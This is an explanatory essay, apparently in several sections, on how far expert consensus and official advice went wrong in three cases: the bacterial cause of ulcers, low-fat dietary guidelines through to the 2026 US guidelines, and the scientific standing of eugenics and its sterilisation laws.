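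Doctors came to accept that an infection can cause ulcers, but they revised their view of acid rather than abandoning it. Researchers think the bacterium weakens the layer of mucus that protects the stomach and duodenum, so that acid can reach the tissue underneath, and doctors still prescribe acid-lowering drugs along with the antibiotics. Aspirin and related painkillers also cause ulcers, often in people without the infection. Whether stress contributes is still disputed.

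### How long did practice take to catch up?

In February 1994 a conference convened by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. That is a reasonable date for the change of consensus, though a few specialists still objected. A 1995 article in *The Lancet* asked whether the bacterium was a cause of disease or "simply an opportunist".

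Most American doctors took longer to change their prescriptions. The CDC's *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment* reports that in 1995 about 75% of ulcer patients were still treated mainly with acid-lowering drugs and only 5% got antibiotics. Nearly 90% of people with ulcers blamed them on stress or worry. The Food and Drug Administration did not approve an antibiotic for ulcers until 1996, and the CDC began a campaign to inform doctors and patients a year later.

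The conference may have slowed the switch to antibiotics a little. It told doctors to treat only patients who had tested positive, and the most accurate test required an endoscopy, even though about 19 in 20 patients with duodenal ulcers were infected. One doctor, Mark Feldman, argued that colleagues who stuck with the older drugs should not be considered old-fashioned, since those drugs were safe and convenient while antibiotics could have serious side effects. His points about the drugs were true, but most patients treated with the older ones had ulcers that would return. The researchers who had collected the prescription figures called them "amazing" and thought most European doctors had already switched.

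### Resistance or caution?

Marshall says he was certain in 1983 that everyone would accept the theory at once and that antibiotics would be the main treatment within two years. Van Der Weyden and colleagues blame the "inevitable resistance of the medical establishment" for the delay. The Nobel committee, which gave Marshall and Warren the 2005 prize in medicine, praised them for challenging "prevailing dogmas". The Gastroenterological Society of Australia did turn down Marshall's proposed talk about the 100 patients, and some gastroenterologists called the theory "preposterous".

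The physician Kimball Atwood thinks this story is largely a myth. In Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy*, he argues that the discovery could hardly have come much earlier, because it required flexible endoscopes and new methods for growing hard-to-culture bacteria. He also points out that in the same period researchers showed that Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease and toxic shock syndrome were bacterial and that a virus causes AIDS, which suggests that doctors had no general prejudice against infectious causes.

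Atwood's reading fits the years up to 1993 better. Doctors did not ignore the theory. Microbiologists began looking for the bacterium as soon as Marshall presented it in Brussels in 1983, and *The Lancet* ran an editorial that called the work "very important indeed" if the hypothesis proved right. Ten years isn't long for the next steps, since researchers had to find drugs that would eradicate the bacterium, give them to patients, and wait a year to see whose ulcers returned.

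Caution is a weaker excuse for doubting that the bacteria were in the stomach, because anyone with a silver stain could check. Warren says *The Lancet* held up the 1984 paper for months because the editor couldn't find reviewers who believed it. Martin Skirrow, a British authority on similar bacteria, then had his laboratory study a short series of cases and sent the journal the results. The paper appeared unaltered two weeks later. The wait for trials also can't explain what doctors prescribed in 1995, because the trial results were already available.

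The treatment of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, is harder to defend. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. In 1967 he proposed that a state hospital give his mixture to 50 patients and the usual treatment to another 50. The authorities refused, and a medical disciplinary committee fined him the following year. Atwood thinks they probably treated him unfairly, but notes that Lykoudis never identified a bacterium and that his testimonials looked just like a quack's. That was a good reason not to approve the mixture, but a much worse reason not to test it, since a trial with 100 patients would have helped to show whether it worked.

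### Did researchers share results too readily?

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman drew a different lesson from the ulcer story. He thought Palmer's result had reached and convinced too many people. In his computer model, scientists choose between two theories, which are like two treatments with unknown success rates. In each round, every scientist tries only the treatment that looks better to them. They then use the rules of probability to update their beliefs, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

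Suppose the better treatment cures 60% of patients and its rival cures 50%. If a scientist tries the better one on ten patients, three or fewer will be cured about 5% of the time. If everyone hears about such an unlucky trial, they may all switch to the rival, and then nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake. If only a few colleagues hear about it, the others keep using the better treatment and may discover that it works. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner, but more often agreed on the wrong answer.

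According to a University of Washington lecture, Zollman concluded that some researchers would have kept working on bacteria if news of Palmer's study had spread more slowly, or if each theory had had a few dogmatic defenders. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warns against combining the two remedies, because together they prolong disagreement too much and are worse than either alone.

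The ulcer story is a poor example of the danger the model describes, though that danger may well be real. If Radomski and colleagues are right, researchers had largely dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer had any results to share. They add that a mistake which reaches more people also has more chances of being caught. On their account, hardly anyone was still working on the question, so it is no surprise that nobody challenged Palmer's choice of stain. His error also differed from those in the model, which come from bad luck and tend to even out as more results come in. More biopsies with the same stain would still have missed the bacteria.

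Radomski and colleagues looked for a historical case to replace this one but found no good substitute. Scientists also rejected continental drift too early, even though it was a better theory, but its American critics were not misled by one widely shared false result.

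## Was the advice to eat less fat overturned?

Trials with about a hundred patients each were enough to change most doctors' minds about ulcers. Researchers have tested diets against heart disease on tens of thousands of people, and they still disagree about the results. The dispute is hard to follow partly because the old advice to "eat less fat" combined three claims:

- People should cut their total fat, to about 30% of the calories they eat.
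- People should cut saturated fat, the kind in butter, cheese and fatty meat, to about 10% of calories.
- People should limit the cholesterol in their food, much of which comes from eggs.

A US Senate committee made all three recommendations in 1977, and British advisers adopted the same targets for total and saturated fat in 1983. American authorities have since reversed the first recommendation and revised the third. The second is still official advice in both countries, but researchers disagree about how much it helps and whom.

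### Was there a consensus in 1977?

All three claims came from the diet-heart hypothesis. On this view, saturated fat and cholesterol in food raise blood cholesterol, which damages the arteries and leads to heart attacks. By the 1960s, feeding experiments had shown that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol and that polyunsaturated fat, the main kind in corn and soya oil, lowers it. Other studies had found more heart disease among people with higher blood cholesterol. But nobody had shown that changing people's diets would prevent heart attacks.

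The best-known evidence came from physiologist Ancel Keys's Seven Countries Study, which covered 12,763 men in Europe, Japan and the United States. Heart disease tended to go with high blood cholesterol, which tended to go with eating a lot of saturated fat. Keys acknowledged that this kind of study can reveal relationships but not causes. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a critique of the American limits, adds that he recorded the diets of fewer than 5% of the men.

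Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the U.S. Senate committee, predicted in his introduction to its *Dietary Goals For The United States* that many people would say "we have not proven our point", and they did. The American Medical Association thought there were too few data to recommend such changes to a whole country. By Hegsted's account, the president of the National Academy of Sciences told him that the Academy's nutrition board would never support "that kind of nonsense".

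At a hearing that July, shown in a film by Retro Report, Robert Olson of St. Louis University pleaded for more research before the U.S. Senate committee announced anything to the public. George McGovern, the chairman, replied that senators can't wait "until every last shred of evidence is in". When the committee published a second edition in December, its members called the first "controversial".

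The advice became government policy in February 1980, when the US departments of agriculture and health published the *1980 Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The same year, the National Academy of Sciences published *Toward Healthful Diets*. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, critics attacked this report for suggesting that changing one's diet had not generally been proven to help.

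Officials continued to describe the evidence in very different ways. In 1988 the U.S. *Surgeon General's Report on Nutrition and Health* called the science behind its findings on diet "even more impressive" than the evidence on tobacco had been in 1964. A year later a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy, published its own review. The committee had started from the understanding that there was a "lack of consensus" on how diet contributes to chronic disease.

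There was no expert consensus in 1977. Many researchers supported the advice to eat less fat, but officials adopted it before the others agreed. McGovern had a fair point, since waiting for proof would also have led to deaths if the hypothesis was right. But that was an argument for acting under uncertainty, and the public mostly heard the advice without hearing that the evidence was uncertain.

### The trials the committees could have read

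Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2015) looked for every relevant randomised trial from before 1983 and concluded that the evidence did not support introducing the guidelines. They found six trials with 2,467 participants, all of them men and most of whom already had heart disease. In the groups that changed their diet 370 men died, and 370 also died in the comparison groups, which were almost the same size. Heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups and 216 in the comparison groups. Neither the American nor the British report had mentioned any of these trials.

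The matching death counts are weaker evidence against the advice than they seem. The trials were so small that their pooled result is compatible with anything from 22% fewer deaths from heart disease to 25% more. Most of them also replaced animal fat with vegetable oil and left total fat high, so they hardly tested the 30% target. The one trial of a low-fat diet had 252 patients, of whom 20 died on the diet and 24 off it. Only one trial, in Sydney, tested a diet with 10% saturated fat, and a larger share of men died on the diet (39 of 221) than off it (28 of 237).

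Critics of Harcombe and colleagues replied that feeding experiments and population studies also counted as evidence, and that governments seldom wait for randomised trials before setting policy. Trials that advise people what to eat may also underestimate the effect of guidelines, because people often ignore advice, whereas guidelines can change what manufacturers put in food. Christine Williams, a British professor of nutrition, objected in FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'* that the relevant question is whether all the evidence up to 2015 supports the guidelines.

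Harcombe and colleagues seem right about the history. The committees gave 276 million people advice that no trial had tested in that form. That doesn't mean the advice was wrong, and answering Williams's question requires later evidence.

### Total fat

The largest test of cutting total fat was the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial with 48,835 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79. Between 1993 and 1998, researchers randomly assigned 40% of them to a programme of group and individual sessions. These women aimed to cut fat to 20% of calories, well below the 1977 target, and to eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. The rest received educational leaflets.

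Howard, Van Horn and colleagues (2006), in *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease*, reported that over an average of 8.1 years, 0.63% of the women in the programme developed coronary heart disease each year, compared with 0.65% of the comparison group. Stroke rates were also nearly identical. The women in the programme had changed their diets, but by less than the researchers hoped. In the sixth year, the share of calories they got from fat was about 8 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.

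The trial was large enough to rule out smaller effects than the early ones could. Its result for coronary heart disease is hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 10%. That result applies only to older women, and the researchers designed the trial mainly to test whether the diet prevented cancer. Prentice, Aragaki and colleagues (2017), in *Low-fat dietary pattern and cardiovascular disease*, followed the women for longer and still found no overall difference. Healthy women with normal blood pressure had 30% less coronary heart disease while the programme lasted, but they also had more strokes.

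In *Dietary fats* (*BMJ*, 2016), Veerman noted that the 2015 US guidelines dropped total fat as a concern. American authorities now tell people to watch the type of fat they eat, not the total. This counts as a reversal because it contradicts the original claim. Not all other authorities have followed. In 2023 the World Health Organization still suggested that adults limit fat to 30% of calories, though its reason was to avoid weight gain.

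### Dietary cholesterol

Early experiments with rabbits helped persuade researchers that cholesterol in food was dangerous, but people respond to it differently. The human liver makes most of the body's cholesterol and usually makes less when people eat more of it, so eating eggs raises blood cholesterol less than one might expect.

Veerman also lists dietary cholesterol among the concerns that the 2015 guidelines removed. That slightly overstates the change, because the guidelines dropped the numerical limit but still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet. Foods high in cholesterol also tend to be high in saturated fat, so anyone who follows the advice on saturated fat will usually eat less cholesterol too. The change looks like a revision, because American officials stopped treating dietary cholesterol as a separate target but did not decide that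 it was harmless in any amount.

### Saturated fat

The claim about saturated fat has much more evidence on both sides. One of the most awkward results for its supporters came from a trial that Keys himself helped to run. From 1968 to 1973, the Minnesota Coronary Experiment randomly assigned 9,570 people in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home to one of two diets prepared to look alike. One was high in saturated fat. The other replaced much of the animal fat with corn oil and corn-oil margarine, which cut saturated fat from 18.5% to 9.2% of calories.

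The diet lowered blood cholesterol by 13.8%, as the researchers had predicted, but it did not reduce deaths. They did not publish these results until 1989, 16 years after the trial ended, and left out several planned analyses. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered some of the missing data from magnetic tapes and paper files. They pooled the Minnesota results with those of four similar trials and found no sign that replacing saturated fat with these vegetable oils prevented deaths.

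Ramsden and colleagues also found that the risk of death was 22% higher for every 30 milligrams per decilitre that a participant's cholesterol fell. The corn oil can't explain this, because the same pattern appeared in patients on the ordinary diet. Illness can lower cholesterol, so levels may have fallen because people were already dying, rather than the fall causing their deaths. The link remained after Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for weight loss and falling blood pressure, two signs of frailty, but such adjustments rarely capture everything about a patient's health.

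A more basic weakness of the Minnesota trial is that hospitals discharged patients throughout, so researchers followed the average participant for only about 15 months. Heart disease develops over decades, so even an effective diet might well do little in that time. The long delay in publishing is still hard to excuse. For years, reviewers judging the hypothesis lacked the results of its largest trial, and Ramsden and colleagues argue that gaps like this made vegetable oil look better than it was.

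*Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*, a 2020 review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, included only trials that lasted at least two years, so it left out the Minnesota trial. Its 15 trials had 56,675 participants. People who cut saturated fat had 17% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Cutting saturated fat had little or no effect on deaths. For every 56 people without heart disease who cut saturated fat for about four years, one would avoid a cardiovascular event.

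Two family doctors, Bell and Culp (2022), summarised the same review as "No one was helped" in *Reduction in Saturated Fat Intake for Cardiovascular Disease*. They could say this because the 17% applies only to all cardiovascular events combined, with no clear benefit for heart attacks, strokes or deaths separately. Combining outcomes is a legitimate way to detect an effect that is too small to see in each of them. But non-fatal heart attacks fell by only about 3% in the Cochrane analysis, which is a reason to be wary of the larger figure. "No one was helped" is also too strong, since failing to detect a benefit doesn't prove there was none.

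Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake*, tried to settle who benefits. They pooled 17 trials with 66,337 participants and separated people by their risk of heart disease. Their best estimate was that cutting saturated fat reduces non-fatal heart attacks by 14%, though the data were also compatible with no effect. The same percentage means very different things to different people. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 low-risk people would otherwise have a heart attack within five years, and 200 out of 1,000 high-risk people:

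Low risk: 20 × 0.14 = about 3 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people

High risk: 200 × 0.14 = 28 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people

Steen and colleagues had decided that preventing fewer than 10 non-fatal events per 1,000 people was too small a benefit to matter. They concluded that cutting saturated fat has little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk, but may have important benefits for people at high risk. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

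British specialists who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake* opposed any change to the 10% limit. Nita Forouhi of Cambridge said five years may be too short to see a difference in people at low risk. She objected that the review included the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of total fat that supplied nearly three-quarters of the participants. Tom Sanders of King's College London noted that saturated fat in the British diet fell from 20% of calories in the 1970s to 13% today. Average cholesterol fell too, and much of the drop came before doctors began prescribing statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs. Sanders credits the change in diet, which is plausible, but other things also changed in those decades.

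Forouhi's first objection is a good one. Someone at low risk at 40 may not be at 65, and nobody is likely to run a 25-year trial. But the lack of such a trial also limits what defenders of the 10% figure can claim about healthy younger people, because their case rests on blood cholesterol and population studies, with no direct evidence from trials.

### What do people eat instead?

People who cut one source of calories usually replace it with another, and the replacement may matter as much as the cut. Polyunsaturated fat lowers LDL cholesterol, the form that builds up in artery walls. Compared with butter, white bread and sugar may lower it too. But *Top 10 dietary strategies for atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk reduction* explains that they can also raise triglycerides, another fat in the blood, and lower HDL cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. Overall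 risk may then stay the same.

This could explain much of the conflict between trials. The women in the Women's Health Initiative mostly replaced fat with carbohydrate. The researchers never told them to swap saturated fat for unsaturated, and they cut both, so their LDL cholesterol hardly changed. Polyunsaturated fat was the main replacement in 11 of the 17 trials that Steen and colleagues pooled, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals* (2026). Non-fatal heart attacks fell by 25% in the trials with that replacement.

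The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Cochrane found no significant difference between replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat and replacing it with carbohydrate. The Minnesota patients got plenty of polyunsaturated fat and did no better. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease*, a paper from May 2026, points out that even pooled analyses of randomised trials disagree about saturated fat, and recommends that authorities give advice about whole foods instead. Forouhi, who wants to keep the limit, similarly says that the saturated fat in yoghurt and cheese seems to affect health differently from that in processed meat.

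Some critics go further and blame the low-fat advice for obesity and diabetes. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans*, which favours low-carbohydrate diets, quotes the government's own advisory committee, which worried in 2000 that the advice might lead people to eat too many calories as carbohydrate. The share of calories that American men got from fat did fall, from 36.7% in the late 1970s to 32.3% in 1999–2000. But *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* reports that they also ate more calories overall, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly. To the extent that Americans followed the advice, they did so by eating more of other foods, not by eating less fat. The advice may have encouraged them to eat more, since shoppers could take "low-fat" on a packet to mean healthy, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

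### The guidelines of 2026

In January 2026 the US government published new dietary guidelines with an inverted food pyramid. The picture prominently shows steak, cheese, whole milk and butter, and the text suggests cooking with butter or beef tallow. Yet the guidelines keep the limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat.

It is difficult to follow both. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's article about the guidelines, *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, gives the example of someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, for whom the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. The guidelines recommend three servings of dairy. A cup of whole milk, some full-fat Greek yoghurt and an ounce of cheddar together contain 17 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds 7 more, bringing the total to 24 grams, which is over the limit even without any steak.

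An independent committee of nutrition scientists normally reviews the evidence for about two years, and officials draw on its report when they write the guidelines. The latest committee favoured replacing butter, red meat and full-fat dairy with plant foods and vegetable oils. The government rejected 30 of the committee's 56 recommendations, according to CSPI, an American consumer group that campaigns on nutrition. In 2020 officials left out two of that year's recommendations and explained why in public. This time they objected that the committee had examined every question "through a health equity lens", and commissioned another review from authors they chose.

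CSPI says that seven of the nine authors had ties to the meat, dairy or protein-supplement industries. George Washington University's *The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* (2026) cites a petition in which another campaign group puts the number at eight. The administration had also accused members of the original committee of conflicts of interest, according to the same article. Such ties don't make a review wrong. CSPI's more serious complaint is that the authors worked without public meetings or public comment, which makes their choices harder to check.

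The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, which represents American dietitians, objected to the emphasis on butter, tallow, red meat and full-fat dairy. Official advice therefore poorly reflected expert opinion in both 1977 and 2026. The 1977 advice made nutrition scientists look more united than they were. The 2026 pyramid could suggest that they no longer worry about butter, although the government's own advisory committee had just recommended eating less of it.

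## Was eugenics ever the scientific consensus?

Eugenics is the project of improving the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and a movement grew up around it after 1900, when biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance in peas. Its supporters typically believed three things:

- Intelligence, poverty and criminality depend mainly on heredity, often on single genes.
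- Selective breeding would improve the population quickly.
- The state should therefore restrict who has children.

There was probably never a time when nearly all geneticists accepted all three claims. Around 1910 most of them seem to have thought that low intelligence was hereditary. By the early 1920s they knew that selection would be slower than they had hoped, and they never agreed about what the state should do.

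### How far did the ideas spread?

The belief that a single gene caused mental deficiency spread furthest. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912), the American psychologist Henry Goddard applied Mendel's three-to-one ratio to "feeble-mindedness", a label that covered people with intellectual disabilities but also many who were simply poor or had children outside marriage. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) states that almost all geneticists of the time blamed mental deficiency on a recessive gene, which has an effect only in people who inherit a copy from each parent.

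Students encountered eugenic ideas early, in textbooks and courses. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge ended *Mendelism* (1905), sometimes called the first genetics textbook, by comparing education to manure, which helps the pea plant but does nothing for its offspring. By the late 1920s, several hundred American colleges offered courses that covered eugenics.

Many geneticists also joined the movement. Ludmerer estimates in *Genetics and American Society* (1972) that perhaps half of American geneticists took part at some point. Every member of the first editorial board of the journal *Genetics*, founded in 1916, supported the movement for a time, as did 42 of the 100 American geneticists on the committee of a 1928 congress.

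Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and thirty American states had passed one by 1931. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whose foster family had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant, by her own account through rape. State officials claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded, though the daughter later made her school's honour roll. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the court's opinion that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

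By about 1930 doctors in California alone had sterilised some 6,000 people. In *The Science of Life*, a popular biology book of the time, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells wrote that "it would be difficult to find fault with the results". Historians usually put the American total for the twentieth century at more than 60,000. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law. Britain never passed a sterilisation law, and Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

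### Mainstream science or a divided field?

The novelist Michael Crichton cited eugenics as a reason to distrust climate scientists, since scientists had been wrong before. The historian Naomi Oreskes examined the episode for a book about trust in science and told Rosenberg, in the Salon interview *Why Trust Science?*, that "there was no consensus on eugenics." She points to an argument in *Science* and *Nature* in the 1920s, and to socialist biologists such as J. B. S. Haldane, who objected that eugenic programmes were biased against the poor.

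Ludmerer's figures are a problem for both of them, because half of a profession is too many people to call a fringe but far below the 95% agreement that Vickers requires for a consensus. Membership is also a poor measure of belief, since some geneticists only lent their names and others may have agreed without joining.

Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) side with Oreskes in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. They describe early geneticists as "far from unanimous" and illustrate this with three presidents of Britain's main society for geneticists.

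Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and evolutionary genetics, supported eugenics all his life. He helped found a eugenics society as a Cambridge undergraduate. The national Eugenics Society later paid him £100 a year for a quarter of his working time, and he wrote several important early papers in its offices. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist with Nazi ties, and said the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2024), in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, call eugenic beliefs pseudoscientific. The term fits Goddard's family trees, in which historians have found embellishment and fabrication, but it doesn't fit Fisher's papers.

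Haldane was much more critical. He wrote that science justified many American eugenic practices about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. He also insisted that only evidence could show how far heredity explained the mental differences between children of different classes. But he objected to eugenics that served the rich, not to eugenics as such, and he stayed open to the scientific control of human evolution. He is therefore a weaker example of dissent than Oreskes suggests.

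Lionel Penrose, a doctor, rejected eugenics entirely. In 1938 he published a survey of 1,280 people with intellectual disabilities, which found a mixture of genetic and environmental causes where many eugenicists had expected a single gene. He then succeeded Fisher as professor of eugenics at University College London. His inaugural lecture, *Phenylketonuria* (Penrose, 1946), objected to the word "racial" in the standard definition of eugenics. He removed "eugenics" from the title of the department's journal in 1954 and from the department's name by 1963.

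Aylward and colleagues chose these three men because they differed, so the cases show the range of opinion but not how common each view was. Their article also contains evidence that support was widespread. At least four of the genetics society's first six presidents belonged to the Eugenics Society at some point. But after the Eugenics Society wrote to the geneticists in 1927 to ask for their support, its council elected only four of them as new members at its next meeting.

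### The critics, and those who kept quiet

One early attack came from inside the movement in 1913, when David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London criticised the studies of Charles Davenport, the leading American eugenicist. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, Heron thought Davenport's "fallacious methods of reasoning" were holding back the true progress of eugenics.

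Other doubts stayed private. In January 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on fruit-fly genetics, wrote to Davenport to complain of "reckless statements" in a journal that published a good deal on eugenics. *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Morgan, 2024), a Harvard thesis whose author shares the geneticist's name, reasonably warns historians not to mistake silence for complicity, though silence isn't evidence of dissent either.

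Ludmerer finds that few American geneticists criticised the movement in public before the mid-1920s, when Congress was preparing to restrict immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York, had reported to Congress that the recent immigrants were biologically inferior. The geneticist Herbert Jennings used Laughlin's data to calculate that a European-born population with the 1890 mix of nationalities would send practically as many people to institutions as one with the 1910 mix. Congress passed the restrictions in 1924 anyway.

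Over the next few years Edward East, William Castle, Raymond Pearl and Thomas Hunt Morgan also criticised the movement in print. Pearl wrote in 1927 that orthodox eugenicists were contradicting "the best established facts of genetical science". All four had sat with Jennings on the first board of *Genetics*, so the same five men can be cited as evidence that geneticists supported eugenics or that they opposed it, depending on the year. The public would have heard little dissent from American geneticists in 1912 and a good deal in 1927.

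British geneticists had a chance to speak as a group in 1934. A rabbit breeder named E. C. Richardson, angered by Nazi claims about "Jewish blood", proposed that their society's committee be free to comment on heredity in the press. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. Haldane, then president, had privately supported a protest but feared it would split the society. Redcliffe Salaman, a potato geneticist who seconded the motion, had written to *The Times* four years earlier that geneticists had been unwise to stay aloof from eugenics. He feared that their aloofness let eugenicists speak as though the whole profession supported them.

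In 1939 a group of geneticists at a congress in Edinburgh issued a statement now known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. The signatories, who included Haldane and Huxley, rejected race prejudice and argued that nobody could compare people's genes fairly while their living conditions were so unequal. They also wanted society to improve the health, intelligence and temperament of later generations through voluntary selection. Ludmerer describes the manifesto as a condemnation of eugenics, racism and Nazi doctrines, but this is only partly right, because the signatories rejected the eugenics of Davenport and Hitler and proposed a different kind.

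### The calculation that undercut the programme

In 1912 Davenport predicted that if institutions kept "defectives" from having children for one generation, their number in the next generation would fall "to practically nothing". Punnett, himself a committed eugenicist, showed in 1917 that this was impossible, even if a single recessive gene caused the trait.

Everyone has two copies of the gene. Let q be the share of all copies in the population that are the harmful version. If people mate at random, q² of them have two harmful copies and show the trait, while 2q(1 − q) have one harmful copy and are healthy carriers. If nobody with the trait has children, only carriers can pass on the harmful version. Half of the copies they pass on are harmful, so the share in the next generation is:

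q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q²) = q ÷ (1 + q)

After n generations, starting from a share of q₀, it is:

qₙ = q₀ ÷ (1 + n q₀)

Suppose that 1 person in 100 has the trait. Then q₀ is 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For the trait to fall to 1 person in 1,000, q must fall to about 0.0316, and for 1 in 10,000 it must fall to 0.01. Rearranging the formula gives the number of generations:

1 in 1,000: n = 1/0.0316 − 1/0.1 = 31.6 − 10 = about 22

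1 in 10,000: n = 1/0.01 − 1/0.1 = 100 − 10 = 90

At 30 years a generation, that is about 650 years and 2,700 years. The trait declines slowly because most of the harmful copies are in healthy carriers, whom nobody at the time could identify. At the start, 18% of people are carriers, and the 1% with the trait have only a tenth of the harmful copies. When the trait has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the people with it have only a hundredth of the remaining copies.

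Punnett concluded that it would take about 8,000 years to reduce feeble-mindedness from 3 in 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000. Opponents of sterilisation used his figures in pamphlets. In New Zealand, the Hauraki Plains Gazette's *The Feeble-Minded* (1928) reported them and added that the laws of heredity might have changed long before anybody saw the benefit.

### Why supporters were unmoved

Fisher replied in 1924 by presenting the same mathematics differently. Punnett had asked how long it would take to make the trait very rare. Fisher asked how much it would fall in each of the first few generations. The formula gives these results when 1 person in 100 has the trait at the start:

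| Generations | People with the trait per 10,000 | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 83 | 17% |
| 3 | 59 | 41% |
| 10 | 25 | 75% |
| 22 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 99% |

Someone who thought the country was filling up with "defectives" would have seen a fall of 41% within a century as a good reason to start. Fisher added that people with the trait often had children with one another, which would make selection work faster than Punnett had assumed. So the Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* is wrong to claim that the mathematics showed sterilisation would never appreciably reduce mental deficiency, because on the eugenicists' own assumptions it would have done so.

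Those assumptions were the real weakness. The 17% figure assumes that 1 in 100 people had the trait. At Punnett's 3 in 1,000, it drops to about 10%. The model also implies that nearly one affected person in five should have an affected parent. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had spent years among such families, put the true figure at about one in twenty. Undiagnosed parents may explain part of the gap, but it is large. The Eugenics Society printed Fisher's number in thousands of pamphlets in the summer of 1930. By October, Fisher complained, most of its campaign committee were afraid to mention it.

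They dropped the number but continued the campaign. Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, finds no committed eugenicist who changed sides because of the calculation. Punnett himself took it as a reason to look for ways to identify carriers, so that they too could be discouraged from having children. Even Jennings, who did much to explain the mathematics to the public, thought that "every case saved is a gain". Many supporters of sterilisation did not care whether the cause was heredity, because they thought people with intellectual disabilities made bad parents and cost too much to keep in institutions.

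Jennings therefore counts as a critic of eugenics if the word means the race and class doctrines of Davenport's movement, and as a supporter if it means any wish to influence who has children. Paul thinks many disputes about the history of eugenics are really about this definition. Oreskes's disagreement with those who call eugenics mainstream seems to be partly about it too. Geneticists widely supported the general aim, but gave much less support to the laws that governments passed in its name.

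### What ended its standing?

Ludmerer argues that geneticists withdrew their support for eugenics in large part because they learned that most traits depend on many genes and that the environment matters too. Paul objects that the dates don't fit. The main discoveries came between 1904 and 1918, and eugenicists made several of them, but Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Paul suggests that the Depression led to these laws, because sterilising people and sending them home was cheaper than keeping them in institutions.

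Paul concedes that discoveries can take decades to have an effect. Penrose's survey, for example, appeared only in 1938, and old ideas lasted longer in some fields than in others. *Genetics, Medicine, and Practical Eugenics*, a psychiatric paper from 1948, still maintained that "no serious worker" had wanted to abandon single-gene explanations of schizophrenia. Better genetics probably discredited the belief in single genes and quick results, but it could not by itself discredit the laws, because their supporters had other reasons for them.

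The Nazi crimes did more to discredit eugenics, but they did not end it. In the 1950s and 1960s prominent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, again argued for some control over reproduction. Paul credits the movements for civil rights, women's rights and patients' rights with the final change. By the mid-1970s many people regarded having children as a private matter in which the state should not interfere, and they came to cite the selection formula, unchanged since 1917, as obvious proof that eugenics was futile.

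Sterilisation continued through most of this period. Alberta repealed its law in 1972, and North Carolina's programme lasted until the 1970s. Sweden ended its programme in the mid-1970s after sterilising about 63,000 people, not all by force. Japan kept a eugenic law until 1996. The US Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

### Which part was a scientific error, and which a moral one?

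The belief that a single gene causes low intelligence was a scientific error, and so was Davenport's promise that eugenics would show results in one generation. Researchers corrected both in the ordinary way, with surveys and arithmetic. The broader claim that heredity influences intelligence was correct, and selective breeding does work on animals.

Forcing people to undergo surgery was morally wrong, and would have been even if Davenport had been right about the genes. Some people saw this at the time. The writer G. K. Chesterton published a book against eugenics in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. Neither was a geneticist, so a survey of geneticists would not have included either of them.

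Better evidence might have saved Carrie Buck from sterilization, because Virginia never showed that she had a hereditary defect. But only a right to refuse the operation could have protected someone whose disability really was hereditary.

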